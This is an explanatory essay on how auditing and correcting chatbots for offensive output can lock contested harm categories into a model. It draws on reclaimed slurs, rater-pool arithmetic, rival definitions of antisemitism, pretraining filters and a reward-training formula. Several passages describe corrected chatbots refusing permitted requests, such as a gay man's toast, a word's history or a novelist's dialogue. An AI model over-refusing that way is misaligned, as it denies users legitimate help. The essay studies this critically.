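# Does Fixing an Audited Harm Entrench the Auditor's Categories in an AI Model?

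## What it means to fix an audited harm and to entrench a category

In an audit of an AI chatbot for offensive output, the developer or an outsider collects what the system writes and sorts it using a stated list of harms, such as threats, insults or attacks on a person's identity. The developer then makes a correction, changing the system so that it stops producing the offensive output. Few people object to auditing or correction in general, but some categories on the list depend on judgements about social groups and what offends their members, and informed people disagree about these judgements. When a developer trains a model to avoid output in such a category, one side of that disagreement may become a lasting property of the model and of other systems that depend on it.

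### One reply, from audit to correction

Reclaimed slurs are a good example, which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) describe in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* as terms that have been used against a marginalised group and that members of the group have taken up as markers of identity and solidarity. Following the philosopher Robin Jeshion, they distinguish pride reclamation, where the word becomes an acceptable name for the group (as "queer" has), from insular reclamation, where members use it to express camaraderie but it remains unacceptable as a general name.

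Suppose a gay man is planning a birthday party. He tells a chatbot about his friends, calls them and himself by a slur they use fondly among themselves, and asks for a toast in the same style. The chatbot writes a toast that includes the slur.

An auditor with thousands of replies to check will probably not read this one with the friends in mind. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that assigns a text a category or a score. The language-model testing program garak includes a detector for identity attacks, which it defines as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". The detector returns a number between 0.0 and 1.0, where 1.0 means it has found a vulnerability. The number comes from Perspective API, a Google service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service scores a short text without its speaker,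 target or conversation, so the score would not take the party or the friends into account.

Evidence from social media suggests that the toast would have a poor chance. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared how eight language models and Perspective's identity-attack score judged 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, with the majority view of annotators from the communities concerned. With the three slurs pooled, agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post. However, WildGuard is designed mainly to moderate exchanges between people and chatbots, and these were free-standing posts. The figures show how such tools handle reclaimed words outside the setting they were designed for, not the error rate of an actual chatbot audit.

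If the auditor classifies the toast as an "identity attack", that classification becomes the example's label, the answer that training or testing will treat as correct.

How the developer uses the label depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers people, using example answers, rankings of answers or rewards. The developer could filter similar text out of the pretraining corpus, but post-training is the obvious place to act for a chatbot already in use.

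Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind built in 2022, is an early but unusually well-documented case of this. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). One, called "no identity attacks", forbade negative or hateful comments aimed at someone for aspects of their identity, such as where they come from or how they look. Raters saw a rule, tried to steer Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged the conversation on a five-step scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers merged the two "break" answers and the two "follow" answers, and discarded "unsure". They used the results to train a reward model, a classifier that estimates whether a reply broke a given rule. Reinforcement learning then pushed Sparrow towards replies that scored well on the rules and on the raters' general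 preferences. People who tried to make the finished system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

In a process like this, the toast is one conversation marked "break". A rater who could not decide whether a gay man's toast attacks gay men would have had no effect on training, because "unsure" ratings never reached the reward model. The reward given to the chatbot doesn't include a reason, so the chatbot may learn to avoid the slur, the fond tone or gay men's parties altogether, depending on which features of the flagged replies the reward model picked up.

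### Three tests of entrenchment

The correction has worked, in the auditor's sense, if the chatbot stops writing replies like the toast. Three other tests check whether it has also entrenched the category.

The correction may apply the auditor's category to cases nobody audited. Suppose the auditor looked only at friendly chat. After the correction, a student asks for the history of the word, a novelist wants it in a line of dialogue, and a lesbian user jokes with a different reclaimed term. If the chatbot refuses all three, it is applying the category well beyond the evidence for it. The developer wants some generalization, since a correction that covered only the audited prompts would be useless against a new insult. The prompts to examine are therefore new ones whose labels informed people would dispute.

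The category may also survive a change of rule. Suppose the developer talks to gay users, accepts the complaint and rewrites the policy so that affectionate use of reclaimed language within the group no longer counts as an attack. If the chatbot still refuses such language, the old category is entrenched in it. Chance and Chang tried something similar on classifiers. They could not steer WildGuard or Meta's LlamaGuard 3 through the prompt. Google's ShieldGemma, which takes its policy from the prompt, responded when they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. But its violation scores fell for derogatory posts too, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The new rule made ShieldGemma more lenient without making it better at telling the two uses apart, so a test of this kind has to check how the model now separates them as well as whether its scores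 changed.

Finally, later checks may miss the category's errors. When the auditor runs the same detector again, it finds fewer identity attacks. The refused toast doesn't show up in that result, because the detector scores what the chatbot wrote, and a polite refusal contains nothing to flag. The check is even more circular when one tool supplies the labels, filters the training text and grades the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues say this arrangement rewards errors instead of catching them. To find the mistake, someone would need evidence from outside the detector, for instance by asking users whose requests the chatbot refused.

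A category can meet one of these tests and fail another. For example, a block on a list of words applies to every conversation, audited or not, but a developer can easily delete it.

### Comparison with the uncorrected model

An uncorrected model already carries social categories. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model which faithfully encodes the patterns of natural language necessarily encodes the norms and categories in that language. Some groups of people contribute more to those patterns than others. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.

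Filtering the training text adds a further slant. The builders of one widely used web corpus removed any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues object that this weakens the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, and deprives models of text in which people reclaim slurs. Filtering with classifiers can have a similar effect. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a test of the hate-speech classifier used to filter Dolma, a text corpus for training language models. The classifier rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic. A chatbot may therefore tend to read the word in the toast as an insult before any auditor has examined the chatbot.

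A contested category in a corrected model may have come from the training corpus, so finding it there is little evidence that the correction entrenched it. A better test compares the same model's answers to the same prompts before and after the correction. The comparison might show that the correction added a boundary or hardened a loose one, but it might equally show that the correction loosened an existing one. For example, a model that describes every family as a married man and woman with children already has a rather fixed category of family, and a developer who trains that answer away is loosening it.

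Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow before and after reinforcement learning, using questions about people from different social groups. Some questions were deliberately ambiguous, so the right answer was "I don't know". Accuracy on these fell from 87% to 65% after the training, and the new mistakes tended to follow stereotypes, even though one of Sparrow's rules expressly forbade stereotyping. Anyone who had tested only the trained system would have found some stereotyped answers and could reasonably have blamed the corpus. The training rewarded both replies that raters liked and replies that kept the rules, so the comparison cannot show which reward caused the drop. The researchers attributed much of it to the trained model being less likely to say that it did not know.

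Pretraining filters are harder to study this way because there is no "before" model unless somebody trains a second one on the unfiltered text, which is expensive.

### Where the worry comes from

The concern about fixed categories is older than the current methods of correction. Bender and colleagues used the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models presents "older, less-inclusive understandings" as natural and settled. A trained model keeps the language of its corpus even as social movements deliberately change how people speak, and in 2021 Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, might itself lock a category in, but they mentioned it as a possible way to update a model if someone chose the data carefully and checked the result.

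Weidinger and colleagues illustrate "exclusionary norms" with a model that answers "What is a family?" by describing a man and a woman who marry and have children. That answer leaves out single parents, same-sex couples and childless couples. They distinguish this from a system that works less well for some groups, because here the category itself is defined as if those groups did not exist. They also warn that locking in the norms of one moment may make it harder for people to reclaim terms later.

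"Ontological flattening" is a newer and broader idea. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) uses the term for reducing a disputed meaning that depends on place and history to a narrow technical category, measure or benchmark target, which people then treat as neutral and find hard to challenge. Mushkani sets four conditions for the diagnosis. One is that the people affected have no real standing to challenge or revise the category.

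None of these works tracked an offence category before and after a correction. Bender and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues write mostly about what models absorb from the training corpus. Mushkani's argument is conceptual, and its examples come from urban planning, where labels such as "safe" or "inclusive" stand in for what residents think of a street. The works give good reason to look for entrenchment in corrected chatbots, but they are weak evidence of how much exists.

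### Entrenchment and misclassification

Entrenchment differs from ordinary misclassification, which is an error measured against a set of labels that the parties accept. If the auditor's scheme exempts fond use inside a group and the detector flags the toast anyway, the detector is wrong by the auditor's own standard, and more or better examples may fix it. If the scheme has no such exemption, flagging the toast is correct by that standard, and any objection has to be to the scheme itself. Mushkani makes the same distinction between misclassification, which concerns outputs that are wrong relative to a set of labels, and flattening, which concerns whether that set deserves its authority.

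Both cases occur in real classifiers. LlamaGuard 3's published policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs used among members of a group do neither, so flagging them is a mistake under that definition. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear. It prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups. An affectionate slur seems to fall under both clauses, and making the classifier more accurate will not determine which clause should take precedence.

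Chance and colleagues tried to get an accepted set of labels from the communities themselves, but the annotators rarely agreed. The study collected 21 completed sets of annotations from people recruited through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers, each working on a slur that targets their own community. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 0.80 counts as high, the three slurs scored 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21. The sample is small and unusual, and the annotators saw only the text of each post, without its author, which would lower agreement on almost any question of tone. Still, the result fits the claim by Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, that whether a slur counts as reclaimed varies with the speaker, the observer and the word. The low agreement also affects how to interpret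 the near-chance scores that Chance and Chang report, because their "correct" answers are majority votes among these same annotators.

A plain error can also become entrenched. For example, a tired rater could mark a harmless toast as an attack, and the reward model could generalise from that label so that the chatbot starts refusing toasts. Everyone, including the auditor, would call this a mistake once they saw it, whereas they might still disagree about whether a refusal involving the reclaimed slur was wrong.

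## How a disputed judgement becomes an audit label

To decide whether the birthday toast is an identity attack, an auditor needs a definition, somebody to apply it, and a rule for turning the answers into a verdict. Social scientists have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology this way for decades, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems borrow their methods.

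The method distinguishes the broad concept, the construct (the explicit definition that stands for it), the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. In an audit with human raters, the instruments include written guidelines, the raters, a way of combining their ratings, and a threshold above which the auditor attaches the label. Someone makes a choice at each of these points, and each choice can permanently discard a disagreement.

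### Choosing the definition

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. Nearly everyone opposes such text, partly because the phrase is vague. To measure it, an auditor picks some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and looks for signs a reader could point to in the text. Research on language supplies several, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The auditor counts the signs in each output and adds up the counts.

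The construct is now precise but much narrower than the concept. The audit leaves out groups that are not on the list. Adding up the counts treats comparisons with vermin and with furniture as equally demeaning. Members of the chosen groups might also reject the list of signs. Wallach and colleagues imagine them objecting that it omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

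An auditor will count the toast as an identity attack if they define one by the words in the text, but not if they define it by hostility towards a person. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat disputes like this as debates about values, which they distinguish from debates over how best to measure something whose meaning people already agree on. They want people to argue about values openly, because those affected by a system can hardly join a debate hidden in a formula. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending in the US justice system. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it includes people arrested by mistake and misses people who offend without getting caught. The tool's output is a number from one to ten, and users can't tell from it how reoffending was defined.

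Researchers often don't define the harm they are measuring. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and found that 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Wallach and colleagues described much the same habit in 2025. Two widely used tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from a general definition and leave the rest to crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Crowdworkers may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, but each decides separately and nobody records how.

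### Telling raters what to do

An auditor can give raters either descriptive or prescriptive guidelines. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction. Descriptive guidelines collect raters' own beliefs, much as a survey does, and a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs them. Prescriptive guidelines make raters apply one definition, whether or not they share it. A social media company needs these to enforce a content policy.

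Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed little, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The third group made the same decision with only a short definition, and reached 0.15.

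Annotators applied the detailed guidelines consistently, but the score of 0.78 measures agreement about what the guidelines require. The annotators may have disagreed about hatefulness as much as before, since the people who wrote the guidelines had decided what counted as hateful. Sparrow's raters worked from brief rules. Given the low score with a short definition, their verdicts on identity attacks probably mixed the rule with a good deal of personal opinion.

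Prescriptive guidelines do have an advantage for anyone worried about entrenchment, because outsiders can read a written definition and challenge it. Röttger and colleagues make this point, but warn that guideline writers may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the drafting. Guidelines also cannot cover everything. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

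Even a small addition to the instructions can change the labels. Blodgett and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and others, who asked annotators to judge the toxicity of tweets. Annotators who were first told about possible differences in dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive.

### Choosing the raters

Suppose 70% of people outside a group find a sentence offensive, but only 10% of people inside it do. If an auditor asks 80 outsiders and 20 insiders, and they answer at those rates, 56 outsiders and 2 insiders object. That is 58% of the people asked, so a majority vote labels the sentence "offensive". If the auditor asks 50 of each instead, 35 outsiders and 5 insiders object at the same rates. That is 40%, so the vote labels the sentence "not offensive".

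If outsiders make up a share *w* of the pool, the share of raters who object is 0.7*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), or 0.1 + 0.6*w*. The label flips once outsiders exceed two-thirds of the pool.

A pool that mirrors the population doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the group makes up 5% of the population, and a sentence about the group bothers 10% of insiders and 70% of outsiders. Then 67% of the pool will object, and the people the sentence describes will have had almost no influence on the result. The pool also fails the group when the rates are reversed. If 70% of insiders object but only 10% of outsiders do, only 13% of the pool objects and the sentence passes.

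Audits often have only three to five raters for each item, so the label also depends on which raters happen to be drawn. Five people drawn at random from a large population with the 80–20 mix would produce a majority for "offensive" about 65% of the time, compared with about 32% if the population were evenly mixed.

It may also be unclear who is an insider. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats both social categories and the toxicity of language as constructs that nobody can observe directly. An auditor who sorts raters by the box they ticked on a recruitment form has already adopted one definition of the group.

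### How far demographic groups differ

The gap between 70% and 10% is invented. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studies real gaps using DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image an AI model generated from it. The 637 raters were spread about evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and raters from 20 to 30 of these combinations scored each pair. They scored it twice on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found it themselves and then for how harmful they thought others would find it.

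Overall agreement between raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. This figure probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary outputs, because the researchers favoured pairs that had divided earlier raters.

The average differences between groups were much smaller than in the invented example. When raters scored harm to themselves, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for raters aged 18 to 27 compared with those aged 44 and over. The gaps narrowed when raters estimated the harm to others.

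Small average differences can still change individual labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated audits with five raters per image, drawing all five either from one group or from everyone else. Of the 450 pairs in the "bias" class, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of the remaining raters would have passed. White panels would probably have passed 17 pairs that the others flagged. So the groups that are minorities in Britain and America, where the raters lived, tended to see more harm in these images, whereas in the toast case insiders see less. But DIVE does not show how insiders in the strict sense would vote, since a Black rater might be judging an image about religion or disability.

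In most groups, raters also agreed with one another about as much as they agreed with outsiders. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored highest, at about 1.4. Latinx women scored 1.03, so an auditor who adds one Latinx woman to a pool of five learns very little about what Latinx women think.

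DIVE also compares its diverse raters with more conventional audits. Raters trained in a safety policy had called 24% of the pairs unsafe by majority vote, and two classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34%. All three missed a larger share of what the diverse raters considered harmful in the "bias" class than among sexually explicit images. This result is weaker because the researchers used the higher of each rater's two scores, which favours finding harm. They also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

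### How far countries differ

Most safety datasets contain little information about where raters come from. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched through 1,062 records and found eight datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and their countries. They sorted the countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses a worldwide survey of values to place societies on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

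In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict safety ratings even after the researchers controlled for demographics. The exceptions were DIVE, whose raters all lived in Britain or the United States, and a dataset in which 97% of raters belonged to one zone. In the other six, the zone explained on average less than 5% of the remaining variation between raters, so a rater's country is a poor guide to their judgement.

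For some items, though, the choice of raters determines the label. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into quarters and counted the items that raters from exactly one quarter would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets they could test. One was a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need "to wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. An auditor who had recruited only in the secular countries would have labelled it safe and seen no disagreement.

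The 10% is a rough figure. The researchers counted an item if the estimated probability of such a split was above 0.5, and when they raised this cut-off to 0.7, the share fell to about 3%. Some estimates rest on three raters per quarter, and each quarter combines countries that have little else in common.

An auditor could try to simulate the missing raters with AI. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small language models, and on the one text dataset with ratings from all four quarters, the models did not consistently beat labelling everything unsafe. Larger models may do better, but an auditor would still need real ratings from each region to check them.

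### From many ratings to one label

The auditor usually reduces each sentence's ratings to a single verdict. A majority vote gives the same label to a sentence that 58% of raters object to and one that 99% object to. Röttger and colleagues warn that this conceals informative disagreement and risks discarding minority beliefs, which makes little sense if the auditor collected the ratings to learn what different people think. A developer can train on the full spread of ratings instead, but standard methods are designed for one right answer.

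The way an auditor combines ratings can reverse the verdict. If two raters score an image 4 for harm and three score it 0, the image passes a majority vote because most raters see no harm. But its average score is 1.6, so an auditor who flags any average above 1.5 will flag it.

The label depends just as much on the threshold. In the example of the two pools, 58% of one and 40% of the other objected to the sentence. An auditor who requires 30% to object will call it offensive in both cases, while one who requires 60% will call it offensive in neither. Saakyan and colleagues generally treated any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, but they raised the threshold for one dataset because every item in it would otherwise have counted as unsafe.

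Choosing a threshold means weighing missed insults against needless suppression, and both may harm the same group. Wallach and colleagues point out that if a developer suppresses text that an audit has flagged as demeaning, the system may refuse to advise members of a group on writing about their own lives. A low threshold makes such refusals more likely. The threshold is set in a script, so people who would argue strongly about the trade-off may never learn that somebody has settled it.

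The developer receives the label without any of this history. Annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each example, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. If the auditor later decides that one clause about reclaimed words was wrong, they can't look up which labels depended on it and would have to find and judge those examples again.

### Auditors who start from different definitions

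Two careful auditors can also give opposite labels because they set out to measure different things. Several chatbot audits by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation founded to fight antisemitism, raise this problem. For ADL's *Generating Hate* (2025), researchers asked four models how far they agreed with 86 statements and collected 34,400 responses. Strong disagreement with a prejudiced statement earned 4 points and strong agreement earned 1. There was no neutral option, and the averages left out refusals, although Meta's Llama gave no usable answer 26% of the time. ADL warned that using one scale for every statement could confuse factual errors with prejudice.

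ADL's 2025 audit listed "bias against Israel" separately from "bias against Jews". *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) announced a larger ADL index, based on more than 25,000 chats with six models. The index divides antisemitism into an "anti-Jewish" subcategory and an "anti-Zionist" one, which covers antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism. How much criticism of Israel belongs in the anti-Zionist subcategory depends on the definition of antisemitism, and ADL gives none in the main text of the 2025 report or in the 2026 announcement.

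In its other work, ADL does support a particular definition of antisemitism. Its *About the IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism* recommends the one that the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, adopted in 2016. The definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". This wording is vague, so how it is applied depends heavily on the 11 accompanying examples, some of which concern Israel. ADL seems likely to have judged the chatbots by a similar standard, especially as Fortune's *Campus antisemitism really was that bad and it peaked in 2024* (2026) reports that ADL considers the vilification of Zionism a form of antisemitism.

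ADL defends the definition by arguing that antisemitism keeps changing its form, so people need examples that draw on expert knowledge and the experience of many Jews. It also stresses that over 1,000 institutions use the definition, and that it exempts criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country. The European Commission's *Definition of antisemitism* cites a survey of Jewish Europeans, the vast majority of whom considered the kinds of thing described in the examples to be antisemitic.

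Some of the definition's critics are Jewish too. *Weaponizing Definitions*, an essay in the Jewish publication Evolve, objects that the definition labels much legitimate criticism of Israel as antisemitic and delegitimises Jewish groups that offer such criticism. The essay goes too far in claiming that the definition treats all anti-Zionism as antisemitic, since ADL's account makes the verdict depend on context. But an audit that scores thousands of chats can consider only limited context.

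A group of scholars published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism in 2021 as an alternative to the IHRA definition. The declaration defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews. Under its guidelines, opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not antisemitic in itself, but holding Jews collectively responsible for Israel's conduct is. If a chatbot argued for a single democratic state for Israelis and Palestinians, an auditor using the IHRA definition might flag the answer, because one of its 11 examples is denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination. An auditor using the declaration would not flag it on that ground alone.

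Adding insiders to the pool would not settle this dispute, because they are divided. The Commission's survey is good evidence of what most Jewish Europeans think, but adopting the majority's view still overrides the Jewish minority who disagree. Aryeh Tuchman used to lead ADL's Center on Extremism and now works for the Nexus Project, a group with a rival definition. He told Fortune that ADL's approach comes from genuine concern for the safety of American Jews, but he still thinks it's important to leave room for several approaches.

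Governments can act as auditors too. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its example of a dogma that must not distort a model's answers is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it treats as including the manipulation of how outputs represent race or sex. The order justifies these requirements on grounds of accuracy. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, and argues that the government should not buy systems that sacrifice truth to an ideological agenda.

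Researchers in the tradition of Blodgett and colleagues focus on different harms, which include systems failing to recognise that a social group exists and language that misrepresents how common different groups are in the population. They worry that such language helps keep some groups below others. They could well agree with the order about the Vikings, but not about a chatbot whose stories contain only male surgeons. A developer who trains that chatbot to write about more female surgeons has repaired a harm by the researchers' standard, but may have manipulated the representation of sex under the order.

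The Office of Management and Budget followed in December 2025 with guidance on procurement. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which describe how a model works and how its developer tested it. The guidance does not set a score that a neutral model must reach, so an agency that wants to test a chatbot for neutrality has to decide what counts as a biased answer, who will judge the answers, and how many biased answers are too many.

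## How a correction writes the label into the model

Once the auditor labels the birthday toast an identity attack, the developer must decide where to apply the label. The table lists the main places, from deepest to shallowest. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

| Route | What the developer supplies | What changes | Where the category then resides |
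|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filter | A word list or classifier | The training corpus | In missing text |
| Fine-tuning | Approved replies | The weights | In the weights |
| Reward-based training | Scores for replies | The weights | In the weights, and in any separate reward model |
| Output classifier | A classifier and a threshold | Which replies reach the user | In a separate component |
| Written instruction | A policy in words | The prompt | In the prompt, as the model interprets it |

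### Filtering the text a model learns from

Developers apply pretraining filters before there is a model to correct, and outsiders often can't tell which filters they used. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. Some described word lists, toxicity classifiers or blocked websites, but the reports for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of Claude mentioned no harm filter.

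The choice of filter matters because filters with the same purpose remove different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. The word lists and toxicity classifiers also tended to remove more mentions of women than of men. A list of mostly sexual terms removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Part of this gap comes from the content of the pages, since the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor. A filter that works as its builders intended can still leave a model with less text about women.

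The same list was used to build C4, the web corpus whose "bad words" filter Bender and colleagues criticised. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents in African-American English in C4. They counted about 447,000 without the word list and 281,000 with it, so the list removed 37% of these documents, compared with roughly 8% of all documents. The counts are rough, because three native speakers who read samples of what the classifier had found saw features of the dialect in fewer than half, partly because the classifier had picked up lists of rappers' names.

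Newer filters have a similar tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove web text in African-American English than text in the English associated with white Americans. However, the native speakers judged many of the texts removed by the C4 list inappropriate for a language model to produce, or likely to reinforce stereotypes. They rarely agreed on which ones, and their agreement about stereotypes was no better than chance.

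*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. The C4 list accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs accounted for a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary associated with trans people.

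Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so filters probably do better on ordinary text. The students' reasons show how hard it is to decide what to remove. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads treated sex workers as commodities, but kept others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

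### Keeping toxic text so that a model can recognise it

A model that has rarely seen insults may be worse at telling them apart from other language. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by training versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They had each version continue prompts about minority groups and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

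Before any correction, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone (49.5 against 41.4). After post-training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, it was less toxic (27.5 against 38.9). A method that shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text had a larger effect, even at its weakest setting (16.3 against 36.3). Li and colleagues think that models trained on more toxic text represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, so a correction can suppress it with less damage to the other concepts.

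Li and colleagues did not test whether a model can distinguish the toast from an insult, though their result is encouraging for anyone who wants one that can. Their scores came from Perspective API, so they showed only that a model can learn to avoid Perspective's category more cleanly, including wherever that category is wrong. Text from 4chan would also teach a model much more about insults than about affectionate uses of slurs. To learn the affectionate uses, it would need text by people who use slurs that way.

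O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering training data suppresses precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge. They removed text about biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights, and the model still lacked most of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. But filters for toxic text did not reliably make models harder to push into bad behaviour.

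If they are right, filtering out pages that contain slurs could be a bad tradeoff. A model can be rude without having seen those pages, but knowing how a small community uses a word among its members seems closer to the precise knowledge that filtering does remove.

Other results favour filtering. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), an experiment with very small models, reports that dropping the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced measured bias. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce it as much. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences made little difference, possibly because the rewriting brought in the larger model's own biases.

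Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also cast doubt on the idea that a model must have read about a subject before a developer can control how it responds. They filtered out medical text word by word and could still train the resulting models to behave as intended on medical questions. Medicine differs from abuse, though, in that people disagree far less about which sentences are medical than about which are insulting.

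Developers may also filter less for reasons unrelated to fairness. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained with enough computing power learned best from unfiltered web text. Developers who filter less would have to make more of their corrections in post-training.

### Fine-tuning on approved replies

Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that post-training usually starts with instruction tuning. The developer supplies prompts with good replies, and training makes those replies more probable. To correct the toast, the developer might pair the man's request with a toast that leaves out the slur, or with a polite refusal.

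The auditor's label determines which replies count as good, but the training examples contain neither the label nor the reason for it. The category is spread across the model's weights, mixed with everything else the model learned from the examples, and nobody can read it directly from them.

### Rewarding and penalising replies

In reward-based training, as with Sparrow, the developer adjusts the weights so that replies which a reward model scores highly become more likely. A developer who pursued the score alone would run into trouble, because the model could settle on a few odd replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training then aims for the highest value of

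average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β (beta) is the price of moving. A small β lets the model change a lot.

This has an exact solution. At the optimum, the developer can't gain anything by moving a little probability from one reply to another. *EXACT* (2026) shows that this requires reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) to be the same for every reply to a given prompt. Rearranging gives

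new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* is a single number for each prompt that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Physicists have long used distributions of this form, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered them.

Suppose the reward is 0 for an ordinary reply and −2 for one classed as offensive, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of each flagged reply, relative to the unflagged ones, by exp(−2 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.018. If the toast with the slur was the only flagged reply and had a 10% probability, its odds fall from 1 to 9, or 0.111, to about 0.002. In 1,000 such requests, the model would have written that toast about 100 times before the correction and about twice after it.

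The calculation uses the auditor's verdict but not the reasons for it. Suppose the 10% had consisted of the toast at 5% and a vicious homophobic insult at 5%. Both would fall to about 0.1%, but the model would still be equally likely to write either, so it would have learned nothing about the difference between them.

The correction moves probability from flagged replies to unflagged ones, in proportion to their original probabilities. In this example, each unflagged reply becomes about 11% more likely, including any insult the classifier missed.

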